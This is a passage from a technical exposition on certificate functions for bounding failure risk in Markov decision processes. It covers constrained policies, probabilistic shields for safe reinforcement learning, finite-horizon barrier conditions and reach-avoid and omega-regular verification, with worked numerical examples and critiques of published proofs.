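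(P_u h)(x) ≤ h(x) for every state x outside E and every action u available there.

The other three inequalities stay the same. At state 2, the careful action requires h(2) ≥ h(3)/6 and the quick action requires h(2) ≥ 0.3·h(3). The smallest certificate is therefore (6/35, 0.3, 1), with 6/35 ≈ 0.171 at state 1. The system is still linear, but it has one inequality for each state-action pair instead of each state. The best bound is again exact. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that in any finite decision process, the smallest function that satisfies these inequalities equals the highest risk that a policy can produce.

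The certificate also covers nonstationary policies. The supermartingale proof requires only that the expected value of h after the next step, given the run so far, be no higher than its present value. If the agent randomizes, that expected value is a weighted average of the numbers (P_u h)(x), each of which is at most h(x). This remains true when the weights depend on the agent's memory of the run. So the bound holds for an agent that is still learning, and even for one that is trying to fail. It does not hold for an agent that knows how a random transition will turn out before it chooses, or that can take actions missing from the model.

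### Some policy is safe

To show that a safe policy exists, we need the inequality for only one action in each state:

min_u (P_u h)(x) ≤ h(x).

An agent that always takes the minimizing action turns the process into a chain, and h is an ordinary certificate for that chain. In the example, (2/21, 1/6, 1) passes because of the careful action. To check such an h, we only have to compute the average for each action and look at the smallest.

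Searching for h is harder, because "at least one of these inequalities holds" is not a linear condition. Suppose that in state x the agent can move to y or to z. The condition is then h(x) ≥ min(h(y), h(z)). The values (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) at x, y and z both satisfy it, but, unlike in a chain, their average, (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), does not. Describing the policy by unknown probabilities π(x, u) doesn't help, because the condition becomes

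Σ_u π(x, u)·(P_u h)(x) ≤ h(x),

which multiplies the unknown π by the unknown h.

Funke and colleagues avoid the product by using a flow as the certificate. Let y_c and y_q be the expected number of times that the agent takes the careful and the quick action in state 2, if it starts there. Some policy has a risk of at most p exactly if there are non-negative numbers with

0.6·y_c + y_q ≥ 1

0.1·y_c + 0.3·y_q ≤ p.

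The left side of the upper line is the flow that leaves state 2 for good, and the left side of the lower line is the flow that arrives in U. With p = 1/6, the solution is y_c = 5/3 and y_q = 0. The policy is no longer a separate unknown, since we can compute it from the proportions of the visit counts.

Funke and colleagues give linear certificates for four kinds of claim, assuming that every run ends under every policy:

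| Claim | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Every policy has risk at most p | A function h with P_u h ≤ h for every action |
| Some policy has risk at most p | A flow on state-action pairs that delivers at most p to U |
| Every policy has risk at least p | A function that is at most its one-step update for every action |
| Some policy has risk at least p | A flow on state-action pairs that delivers at least p to U |

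### Finding the lowest risk from below

In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu compute the lowest risk with the kind of function in the third row. They describe it as the largest function S on the undecided states that satisfies, for every action u,

S(x) ≤ K_u(x) + Σ_y P(x, u, y)·S(y).

Here K_u(x) is the probability that action u leads from x straight into U, and the sum runs over the undecided states. The right side is the one-step update of S. Because the inequality has to hold for every action, the problem is linear again. In the example it becomes

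careful: S(2) ≤ 0.1 + 0.4·S(2), which means S(2) ≤ 1/6

quick: S(2) ≤ 0.3

state 1: S(1) ≤ (4/7)·S(2)

and the largest solution is S(1) = 2/21 and S(2) = 1/6, the risks of the careful policy.

Applying the inequality n times under any fixed policy shows that S(x) is at most the probability of failing within n steps plus the contribution to the average of S from runs that are still undecided. If the process eventually leaves the undecided states, that contribution tends to 0 as n grows, so S(x) is at most the policy's risk. Every solution is therefore a lower bound on the risk of every policy, and the lowest risk is itself a solution.

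If the solver stops early, its answer can make the system look safer than any policy can make it, as with value iteration from below. For example, S(1) = 0.05 and S(2) = 0.1 satisfy all the inequalities, but this only proves that every policy has a risk of at least 0.1 from state 2, not that any policy comes close to 0.1. To prove that a policy's risk is low, we should take the policy that the solver suggests and find an ordinary certificate h for it.

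### An agent that can wait

If state 2 also has a third action that stays there with certainty, an agent can wait there forever and never enter state 3. A run that never ends counts as safe, so the lowest risk is now 0 from both state 1 and state 2. But the inequality for waiting is S(2) ≤ S(2), which always holds, so the formula still gives 1/6.

The argument fails because runs that wait remain undecided, so their contribution to the average of S does not tend to 0. Wisniewski and Bujorianu take the formula from a result about expected costs, which assumes that at least one policy eventually leaves the undecided states. This assumption is enough if every step has a positive cost, because waiting forever then has infinite cost and can't be optimal, but when the cost is the risk, waiting adds nothing to it.

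Their value iteration has the same problem. They allow any non-negative starting function, and with the new action each step replaces the value v at state 2 with

min(0.4·v + 0.1, 0.3, v).

If we start from 0, the value stays at 0, which is correct. If we start from 1, it falls to 0.3, 0.22 and 0.188 and approaches 1/6. If we start from 0.1, it stays at 0.1. Every number from 0 to 1/6 is a solution.

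The answer 1/6 is the lowest risk among policies that eventually leave state 2, which is probably the number we want for a job that has to get done.

Upper bounds are not affected. The function (0, 0, 1) passes the test for "some policy is safe" because waiting keeps the average at 0, and it correctly proves that the risk is 0. For lower bounds on the lowest risk, the ranking function of Chatterjee and colleagues must satisfy its condition under every action. Waiting forces this function to be infinite at state 2, so the claimed lower bound there must be 0.

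The flow certificates need more care because, as Baier and colleagues point out, Farkas certificates for lowest probabilities exist only for models in which no policy can circle forever outside U. We can repair the formula by finding all states from which some policy avoids U with certainty and setting S to 0 there. No policy can circle forever among the remaining states, because it would avoid U with certainty and those states would already have been set to 0. In the example, both undecided states get the value 0.

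A different linear program gives the right answer without this search. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, give the agent a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe state, which it can never leave. The best long-run average reward per step is then the highest probability of staying safe forever. Their program looks for this average, g, together with a second function b that accounts for differences early in a run. It minimizes a weighted sum of the values of g subject to two inequalities for every state and action:

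g(x) ≥ (P_u g)(x)

g(x) + b(x) ≥ c(x) + (P_u b)(x)

where c(x) is 1 if x is safe and 0 otherwise.

Their problem has no exit set, but we can apply the program to the example by letting state 4 lead only to itself. For the wait action, the inequality with b becomes g(2) + b(2) ≥ 1 + b(2), so g(2) must be at least 1. The agent can therefore stay safe with certainty. Without the wait action, the minimum is g(2) = 5/6, which matches the risk of 1/6. The drawback of this method is that it adds a second unknown at every state.

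### The cheapest policy within a risk bound

Most agents have a goal besides staying safe. Suppose the agent starts in state 2 and should finish in as few steps as possible on average, while keeping its risk at most 0.2. The quick action finishes in one step and the careful action takes 5/3 steps on average, so we want to use the quick action as often as the risk bound allows.

The visit counts turn this into a linear program:

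minimize y_c + y_q

subject to 0.6·y_c + y_q = 1

0.1·y_c + 0.3·y_q ≤ 0.2

with both counts non-negative. The solution is y_c = 1.25 and y_q = 0.25, for a total cost of 1.5 steps. The agent takes the quick action on 0.25 out of 1.5 visits, so it should choose it with probability 1/6 on each visit. We can check this by computing the risk directly. On each visit, the agent fails with probability (5/6)·0.1 + (1/6)·0.3 = 2/15 and leaves with probability 2/3, which gives a risk of 0.2.

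Wisniewski and Bujorianu trace the linear-programming approach to Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Randomization is useful here because always being quick is too risky, so a deterministic stationary policy has to be careful every time and needs 1.67 steps on average. Memory can partly replace randomization. An agent that is careful on its first two visits to state 2 and quick on the third has a risk of 0.188 and needs 1.56 steps on average.

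The program works because a visit adds the same cost and the same risk whenever it happens. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, later rewards usually count for less. The risk of failure is not discounted, so the timing of a risky action matters. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) cites Altman to show that an optimal stationary policy may not exist in this setting.

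We can also replace the bound with a penalty of λ per unit of risk. At λ = 5, the two actions are equally good from state 2. Always being careful takes 5/3 steps on average and adds a penalty of 5/6, while always being quick takes 1 step and adds a penalty of 1.5. Both total 2.5. Subtracting 5·0.2 for the risk that the bound allows gives 1.5, the same minimum as before. The problem has no duality gap because the best λ recovers the constrained minimum exactly. λ also measures how quickly the minimum number of steps falls as the bound is loosened, so raising the bound from 0.2 to 0.21 would save 0.05 steps.

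### A price that depends on the state

Wisniewski and Bujorianu require the bound at every undecided state and give each state x its own price λ(x). Their Theorem 1 claims that this problem has no duality gap either, but the proof contains an error. The risk from x is

s(x) = Σ_z G(x, z)·K(z),

where G(x, z) is the expected number of visits to z and K(z) is the probability of stepping from z into U. The penalty for x should therefore be λ(x)·Σ_z G(x, z)·K(z). The proof moves the price inside the sum and uses

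Σ_z G(x, z)·λ(z)·K(z).

The expression in the proof weights each failure by λ at the state from which the run fails, but the correct penalty uses λ at the state where the run started. The two agree if λ is the same at every state, but not in general. For the careful policy with λ(1) = 1 and λ(2) = 0, the correct penalty at state 1 is 2/21, while the expression in the proof gives 0 because every failure comes from state 2.

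The error carries over into their algorithm. The linear program they derive from the proof maximizes l(x) − p·λ(x), where l is a cost that includes the penalties. When the process starts in state 1, raising λ(2) increases l(2), which in turn increases l(1), but the objective subtracts only the λ(1) term. The program therefore has no finite maximum, even though the true minimum cost is finite.

Whether the theorem holds depends on how we read it. If each starting state can have its own policy, the ordinary theory of linear programs shows that there is no gap in a finite model where every run ends. But if one stationary policy has to satisfy the bound at every state, as the theorem's feasibility condition suggests, the claim is false. With p = 0.2 again, always being quick at state 2 gives a risk of (4/7)·0.3 ≈ 0.171 from state 1 and takes 2 steps on average, but the risk from state 2 is 0.3,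 which breaks the bound. A stationary policy that satisfies both bounds can be quick with probability at most 1/6, so from state 1 it takes at least 16/7 ≈ 2.29 steps on average. The penalty at state 1 depends only on the risk from state 1, which is within the bound, so the best multiplier is 0 and the penalized problem still gives 2 steps.

The paper also says that the problem becomes a linear program for deterministic policies. But even with a single price, that program gives 1.5 when the process starts in state 2, while every deterministic stationary policy within the bound gives at least 1.67.

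### Relative safety

The other algorithm starts with the set of all deterministic policies that satisfy the bound. It then solves the Bellman equation for the cost, choosing in each state the lowest-cost action that some policy in the set would take. The resulting policy may be unsafe because it can mix actions from different safe policies.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A process passes through three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a safe action, which moves on, and a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on. In the last state, the process fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. If the agent takes one risky action, its risk of failure is 0.1 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.19. If it takes both, the risk is 0.271. With a bound of 0.2, each risky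 action belongs to some safe policy. If the risky actions score better on the objective, the algorithm will choose both and exceed the bound.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu also propose a stricter condition that avoids this. A policy is q-relatively safe if, in every undecided state, the probability of stepping into U is at most q times the probability of stepping into E. Each state has its own condition, so we can freely combine choices in different states. An agent can also compute its policy from information about neighbouring states, which helps when the state space is large.

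For a bound of p, the right choice is q = p/(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.2. If the agent is quick with probability w at state 2, the condition is

0.1 + 0.2·w ≤ 0.25·(0.5 + 0.2·w),

so w can be at most 1/6. This is the same answer as before, because state 2 leads only to itself, U and E.

Their Lemma 5 states that a chain is p-safe "only if" it is relatively safe with this q, but the proof shows the converse, that a relatively safe chain is p-safe. If the condition holds in every state, multiplying it by the visit counts and adding gives S ≤ q·T, where S is the probability of reaching U first and T is the probability of reaching E first. Since T ≤ 1 − S, we get S ≤ q/(1 + q) = p.

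The converse is false, because a safe policy can fail this test. In the three-state example, suppose the agent takes the risky action in the first state and the safe action in the second. Its risk is 0.19, within the bound of 0.2. But from the first state, it steps into U with probability 0.1 and into E with probability 0, so no q is large enough. A designer who relies on the lemma as printed would reject this policy even though it is safe.

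### Shields

An agent that is still learning has no final policy to check. A shield is a program that runs alongside the agent and blocks or replaces some of its actions before they reach the system.

Classical shields are for systems that must never fail. They allow an action only if the agent can still avoid U with certainty from every possible next state. Heck and colleagues note that under this rule no run ever fails, and the shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe. But if most useful actions carry a tiny risk, the shield can block nearly every action.

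The usual probabilistic shields relax the rule one action at a time. They allow an action if the risk of taking it and then behaving as safely as possible is acceptable. In the three-state example with a cutoff of 0.2, the risky action is allowed in both the first and second states because its risk is 0.19 in each. The agent can therefore take it both times and end up with a risk of 0.271. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield of this type over a fixed number of steps and acknowledges that the agent may reach states where the guarantee doesn't hold. In those states, the shield allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

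Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this problem by giving the agent a risk budget, which they call a safety level. It starts at p. Before each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and also chooses what its budget will be in each possible next state. The shield enforces two rules:

- The average of the next budgets is at most the current budget.
- In each state x, the budget is at least β(x), where β is a function that passes the test min_u P_u β ≤ β and equals 1 on U.

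The rule about β ensures that the agent always has an allowed action and that the budget is 1 whenever the agent fails. The budget is thus a non-negative supermartingale that starts at p, so the earlier proof shows that the risk is at most p. Each state is now paired with a budget, which records how much risk the agent may still take and summarizes the relevant history.

In the running example, suppose p = 0.2, the start is state 2 and β(2) = 1/6. After a careful action, the agent's next budget must be 1 in state 3 and can be 0 at the exit. In state 2 it can be as high as 0.25, because 0.4·0.25 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the agent is still in state 2 after a second careful action, its budget can rise to 0.375, which now allows the quick action because that needs 0.3. This gives the earlier policy of careful twice and then quick. The budget grows because none of it has to be reserved for runs that have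 exited.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every stationary policy in this enlarged model is safe, so the guarantee also holds during training. If β is the exact lowest risk, the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best of all safe policies. If β is only an upper bound, the achievable reward approaches the optimum as β approaches the lowest risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. These results require knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

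They tested the shield in six environments, from a grid with 81 states to a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000, with risk bounds between 0.001 and 0.05. They computed β by interval iteration and trained the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The shielded agent stayed within the risk bound throughout training in every environment. On the four grid problems, its expected reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly on two problems where the direct route was too dangerous. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods that learn to respect the constraint during training, seemed to learn it, but neither obtained good rewards in all the environments.

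### What a shield cannot know

A classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, a probabilistic shield cannot do both when the bound is strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof for a bound of 0.5 uses a process that goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. On either side, the agent can choose an action that is certainly safe or one that certainly fails. An agent that fails on only one side has a risk of 0.5, which counts as safe under the bound, while an agent that fails on both sides has a risk of 1. Suppose the process goes left and the agent chooses to fail. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it may be interfering with a safe agent that fails only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block failure on the right to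 keep the risk within the bound, which would interfere with the safe agent that fails only on the right.

The risk budget avoids this problem by requiring the agent to also divide its budget before the process goes left or right, for example 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Heck and colleagues define a shield that uses only the run so far and the agent's choices of actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims a shield that admits exactly the safe policies, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. A model with known probabilities is a special case, so this claim can be compatible with the impossibility theorem only if the shield uses more information than Heck and colleagues' definition allows.

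Without such information, a shield has to rely on an assumption about how the agent behaves in unseen branches. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible there. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let an unsafe one through. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as unsafely as possible, which guarantees safety but blocks much more.

In the three-state example, suppose the bound is 0.2 and the agent flips a fair coin between the two actions in the first state. This adds 0.045 to the lowest possible risk of 0.1. The optimistic shield allows the coin flip because the bound leaves room for an increase of 0.1. The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271, and allows only the safest actions until the agent has reduced that risk by at least 0.071. The coin flip reduces it by only 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield blocks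 it.

A better compromise is to decide in advance which risks to allow, such as failure on the left but not on the right. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that such shields always exist, and there are usually many. To get close to one, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's choices. They add a choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still satisfies the bound. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can leave too little allowed risk to add a useful one later.

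The shield can also learn from the agent while the agent runs, but it may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit failure on whichever side the agent takes, left or right. The agent would then fail in every run, even though each update would look safe by itself.

Heck and colleagues compared several shields on small grid worlds, drone delivery and power management. The table shows some of their results for an agent that ignores safety. Each entry gives the risk and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The one-action test is the kind of probabilistic shield described above, and the last column shows results for the shield built from a log.

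| Model and bound | Risk without shield | Classical | One-action test | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Smaller drone model, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.200 (66%) |

The one-action test often allowed either almost everything or hardly more than the classical shield. In these cases, the shield built from a log used the available risk much better, though not always. With a random agent on the smaller drone model, it allowed no more than the classical shield. The version that learns while running was only slightly more restrictive and handled about 700 decisions per second on the slowest model. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

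Most shields came close to their final performance after about 40,000 steps of data. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that depend only on the current state, not the history. These were often much more restrictive, as the three-state example suggests. But on the power management problem they were sometimes less restrictive, because a permission learned in one run applies to every later visit to the same state.

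## What if the claim covers a fixed number of steps, or includes reaching the goal?

Take a machine that fails with probability 0.001 at every step and otherwise keeps working, with no exit. The condition Ph ≤ h in the working state is

h(working) ≥ 0.999·h(working) + 0.001·h(failed),

which means h(working) ≥ h(failed) ≥ 1. A certificate can only prove that the risk is at most 1. That is the exact answer, since the machine is certain to fail eventually, but it is no use to someone who needs the machine for 100 steps. The risk over 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095.

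Many real systems are like this machine. Chen and colleagues remark that safety over unlimited time is hard to achieve for most practical systems. A common reason is normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. Eventually, one disturbance is large enough to push the system out of any bounded safe region.

### Letting h rise a little

For a claim about N steps, we can allow h to rise by a small amount β per step on average:

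(Ph)(x) ≤ h(x) + β at every state x outside U and E.

The supermartingale proof changes in one place. The average of h over all runs can now rise by up to β per step, so after N steps it is at most h(x) + βN. It is still at least the probability that a run has stopped in U by then. So

the risk within N steps is at most h(x) + βN.

For the machine, let h be 0 in the working state and 1 in the failed state. The average value of h one step after the working state is 0.001, so β = 0.001 and the bound for 100 steps is 0.1.

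This is slightly more than 0.095 because the bound adds β at every step for every run, including runs that have already failed. If we add β only while a run continues, the total is β times the average number of steps before the run stops, counting at most N. For the machine, that average is about 95.2, and the total is the exact risk. The error grows with the horizon. For 1,000 steps, the bound is 1, while the true risk is about 0.63.

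If a job ends by itself after t steps on average, the same count shows that its risk over unlimited time is at most h(x) + βt. A function that slightly violates Ph ≤ h can therefore still give a useful bound.

### A growth factor

The more general condition that Chen and colleagues study also has a factor α > 0:

(Ph)(x) ≤ h(x)/α + β at every safe state x.

If α is below 1, h may grow in proportion to its size. If α is above 1, h has to shrink by the factor 1/α on average before β is added. The bound comes from applying this rule N times. Let b_0 = h and b_{n+1} = b_n/α + β, so that

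b_n(x) = h(x)/αⁿ + β·(1 + 1/α + … + 1/αⁿ⁻¹).

The claim is that b_N(x) bounds the risk within N steps. Chen and colleagues prove it by backward induction, working from the last step to the first, whereas earlier proofs constructed a supermartingale. As before, let v_n(x) be the probability of failing within n steps.

With no steps left, v_0 is 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, so v_0 ≤ h = b_0. Now suppose that v_n ≤ b_n at every state. At a safe state x,

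v_{n+1}(x) = (Pv_n)(x) ≤ (Pb_n)(x).

Since b_n is h/αⁿ plus a constant, its average is (Ph)(x)/αⁿ plus the same constant. Replacing (Ph)(x) by h(x)/α + β gives b_{n+1}(x). So v_{n+1} ≤ b_{n+1} at the safe states.

At an unsafe state v_{n+1} = 1, so we need b_{n+1} ≥ 1 there. The usual way to ensure this is to require

1/α + β ≥ 1.

Then b_n ≥ 1 gives b_{n+1} = b_n/α + β ≥ 1, and the induction goes through. (There is no exit set in this setting. If we add one, nothing goes wrong as long as β ≥ 0.)

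For the machine, keep h and β = 0.001 and choose α = 1/0.999, the largest value that this requirement allows. The bound is

0.001·(1 + 0.999 + … + 0.999⁹⁹) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰,

which is the exact risk. With this choice of α, the condition has a simple meaning. The function 1 − h is a survival score, and on average it loses at most a fraction β of its value at each safe step. After N steps, the chance of survival is at least (1 − β)ᴺ times the initial score.

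The bound is not exact in general, because it uses the same function h and two constants to describe the risk at every time. In a finite chain, we can always get the exact value by adding the number of elapsed steps to the state and ending the task at step N. The ordinary four inequalities then apply, but with about N times as many unknowns.

### Unsafe states and two case studies

The requirement 1/α + β ≥ 1 is stricter than the proof needs. It covers the case where h is exactly 1 at an unsafe state, but h is often much larger there. Chen and colleagues observe that, at any one state, b_n either only rises or only falls as n increases, so it is enough to check n = 0 and n = N. At n = 0 we already have h ≥ 1 on U, so the only new condition is b_N ≥ 1 on U.

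Suppose that α = 1.1, β = 0.05, N = 10 and h = 0 at the start. Since 1/1.1 + 0.05 is about 0.96, the older requirement fails. The older method still gives a bound of 0.401 if α is reduced to 1/0.95. The new condition holds if h is at least 1.72 on U, and the bound is then 0.338.

There is an easier gain than this one. If h is at least 1.72 on all of U, we can first divide h and β by 1.72, and the older method then gives 0.256.

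The same issue affects the first of their two case studies. A number x starts at −0.9 and is multiplied at each step by a factor drawn uniformly from between −1.5 and 0.5. The safe region is from −1 to 1, N = 50, and the exact risk is 0.2321. They searched for h among polynomials of degree 6 and obtained the following bounds, where the older bound for α below 1 comes from a variant of the older method.

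| α | Older bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9681 | 0.9681 |
| 1 | 0.5903 | 0.5896 |
| 1.002 | 0.6225 | 0.5891 |
| 1.01 | 0.7428 | 0.5915 |

The new bound is at least as good in every row and much better for α above 1. But a user can choose α, and the best bounds in the two columns, 0.5903 and 0.5891, are practically the same.

The parameters that Chen and colleagues print for α above 1 also imply that β was 0 or very close to it. With β = 0, dividing h by αᴺ gives a function that is at least 1 on U and never rises on average. This is an ordinary certificate, and it proves the same bound for unlimited time. One can even find such a certificate by hand. The average of x⁴ one step later is 0.7625·x⁴, and the average of x⁶ is about 1.221·x⁶. So

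h(x) = (x⁴ + x⁶)/2

satisfies Ph ≤ h throughout the safe region, and h(−0.9) is about 0.594. In this system x shrinks quickly towards 0, so nearly all failures happen early and limiting the horizon to 50 steps gains almost nothing. The large gap between 0.59 and 0.2321 is due to the restriction to low-degree polynomials.

In the second case study, x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and each step adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1. The safe region is again from −1 to 1, and N = 20. Over unlimited time this process is certain to leave the safe region, so the horizon matters. With α = 1 the bound is 0.21, which we can reproduce with h(x) = x². The starting value of x² is at most 0.01, and its average rises by the variance of the noise, 0.01, at each step, so the bound is 0.01 + 20·0.01 = 0.21.

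A growth factor helps a little. The best bound the paper reports is 0.19, at α = 0.96, while the bound at α = 1.02 is 0.5. The new condition made almost no difference at any α. The paper doesn't give the exact risk for this example, but a standard approximation for random walks puts it at about 0.04 for the worst starting point. For a fixed α, the conditions are linear in h and β, so in practice one tries several values of α, as the paper does.

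### Reaching the goal

So far, a run that reaches neither E nor U has counted as safe. Suppose now that E is the goal, and let r(x) be the probability of reaching E before U. We want a lower bound on r.

If the process is certain to reach U or E eventually, an ordinary certificate is enough, because then r = 1 − s ≥ 1 − h. In the running example, the certificate (0.12, 0.2, 1) proves that a run from state 1 reaches the exit safely with probability at least 0.88. The true probability is 19/21, or about 0.905.

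If it isn't certain that the process stops, the obvious idea is to reverse the inequalities and look for a function g with

- g ≤ 1 on E and g ≤ 0 on U;
- g(x) ≤ (Pg)(x) at every undecided state x.

As with lower bounds on the risk, this does not prove the bound if the process can loop forever. A robot that circles the same corridor passes with g = 1, although it never arrives. Applying the second condition n times gives only

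g(x) ≤ the probability of having reached E by step n + a_n,

where a_n is the contribution of the undecided runs to the average of g after n steps. So we have to show that a_n becomes negligible.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) gives several ways to do this for systems whose state can be any vector of real numbers. The simplest is to assume that the process leaves the undecided states with probability 1 and to require g to be bounded. Then a_n is at most the largest value of g times the probability of still being undecided, which tends to 0. Conversely, r satisfies all the conditions, so such a g exists for a bound exactly when the bound is true. The assumption holds, for example, when the safe region is bounded and each step adds normally distributed noise.

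Without a bound on g, the symmetric random walk is again a counterexample. If g is the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on a fair coin until he is ruined, the conditions would imply that he is certain to reach a goal he cannot reach.

### Doing without the assumption

If we can't assume that the process stops, we can add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and require

g(x) ≤ γ·(Pg)(x) at every undecided state x.

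The robot in the corridor no longer passes, because g = γ·g has no positive solution. In the proof, the undecided runs now contribute γⁿ·a_n, which tends to 0 for any bounded g, whether or not the process stops.

The discount makes the bound slightly too low. The largest function that satisfies the condition gives a run that reaches E after k steps a weight of γᵏ instead of 1. In state 2 of the running example it is

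g(2) = 0.5·γ/(1 − 0.4·γ),

which is 0.703 for γ = 0.9, 0.820 for γ = 0.99 and 0.832 for γ = 0.999. The true probability is 5/6, or about 0.833. As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches the true value but does not reach it. Xue therefore proves that a certificate of this kind exists for every bound strictly below r(x), and not for r(x) itself.

Xue warns that discounting can fail when there are infinitely many starting states, because one γ has to work for all of them. For example, a process that counts down from x to 0 in steps of 1, with the goal at 0, always reaches the goal, but its discounted value is γˣ, which is close to 0 for large x. If the set A of starting states contains every positive integer, no γ can prove that the probability of reaching the goal is at least 1/2 from every state in A.

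The same trick gives lower bounds on the risk if we drop the goal, require g ≤ 1 on U, and keep the discounted inequality at the safe states.

Another condition avoids the discount by adding a second bounded function w. At every undecided state, g must satisfy g ≤ Pg as before and also

g(x) ≤ (Pw)(x) − w(x).

So w must rise on average by at least g(x) each time the process visits an undecided state x. A bounded w cannot keep rising on a loop that never ends, so g cannot stay positive there. More precisely, summing the inequality over the first n steps shows that a_0 + a_1 + … + a_{n−1} is at most twice the largest absolute value of w. The average of these terms therefore tends to 0, which gives r(x) ≥ g(x).

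In the running example, we can take w to be minus the expected number of remaining steps. Its expected increase per step is exactly 1, and g is never more than 1, so the second condition always holds. The exact values g = (19/21, 5/6) for states 1 and 2 then pass the check. The condition is older than Xue's work, which adds the proof that suitable functions g and w exist for every bound strictly below the true probability. All the inequalities are linear in g and w together, and there is no γ to choose in advance.

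### Reaching the goal within N steps

With a deadline, a loop is harmless, because a run that has not arrived by step N counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues adapt the α and β condition to this case. They require g ≤ 1 on E and g ≤ 0 everywhere else, which is the correct statement when no steps are left. At the undecided states they require

(Pg)(x) ≥ g(x)/α + β.

The lower bound is b_N(x), computed from g as before, provided b_N is at most 1 on E and at most 0 on U.

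Suppose a run starts in state 2 of the running example and has five steps to reach the exit. With α = 1 and β = 0.125, the values g = 0 in state 2, −0.625 in state 3 and 0.375 in state 4 work. The average one step after state 2 is

0.4·0 + 0.1·(−0.625) + 0.5·0.375 = 0.125,

as required, and the bound is 0 + 5·0.125 = 0.625. The true probability is about 0.825. The bound is loose because β also raises b_n at the unsafe state 3. To keep b_5 at or below 0 there, g(3) has to start well below 0, which lowers the average at state 2.

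In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the randomly multiplied number, the goal was to reach a value between −0.6 and 0.6. The exact probability of doing so within 50 steps is 0.7708. With polynomials of degree 2, 6 and 14, their method gave lower bounds of 0.2027, 0.3995 and 0.6080, while an earlier method gave 0.1591, 0.3453 and 0.5732. They ran the earlier method with only one setting of its two parameters, so it might do better with others. Their own method needs only α in advance and finds the best β itself.

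### Requirements that never end

Some requirements are about an entire infinite run. A patrol robot may have to return to its charger again and again, or a control system may have to eventually stay within some range forever. A general form for such requirements uses pairs of sets of states, called requests R and answers B. For each pair, a run must either visit R only finitely often or visit B infinitely often. For the robot, R contains every state and B contains only the charger. For the control system, R contains the states outside the range and B is empty.

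A finite list of pairs can express every requirement that a finite automaton can check by reading the run. These are called ω-regular requirements, and they include everything that can be written in linear temporal logic. We add the automaton's state to the system's state to record what has happened so far.

In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) split the proof of such a requirement into two parts. First, they choose a region I and use an ordinary certificate h, with everything outside I as the unsafe set, to show that a run from x ever leaves I with probability at most h(x). Then they prove that runs that stay in I meet the requirement with probability 1, so the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − h(x).

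One of their examples is a gambler who wins one unit with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49, and stops if he is ruined. Starting with 10 units, he is ruined with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.6703. To prove a lower bound on this, they take I to be the fortunes below some limit y, with

h(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ)/(1 − (49/51)ʸ),

which is the exact probability of reaching y before ruin. While the gambler stays below y, the function y − x falls by 0.02 per step on average and is never negative, so he can't go on playing forever and must be ruined. The bound is about 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200.

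A harder requirement is that the gambler's fortune never drops below 10 and eventually stays above 100. Abate and colleagues prove that a gambler who starts with 50 units meets it with probability between 0.80 and 0.81. They get the upper bound by proving a lower bound on the probability that the requirement fails.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) treats the same class with a different automaton, which always requires visiting one set of states infinitely often. This automaton sometimes has to guess; for "eventually stay in the range forever", it guesses the moment from which the system will stay. The program that constructs the certificate also chooses the guesses. A bad guess can reduce the proven lower bound on the probability, even to 0, but it remains valid.

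### When the average time is infinite

The weak point was the second part of the proof, which must show that runs staying in I meet the requirement with probability 1. The rule that Abate and colleagues take from earlier work uses a function V ≥ 0 for each pair. On average, V must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at every request that is not also an answer. It may rise by a limited amount at answers and must not rise anywhere else. Requests therefore can't continue forever without an answer, because V can't fall below 0.

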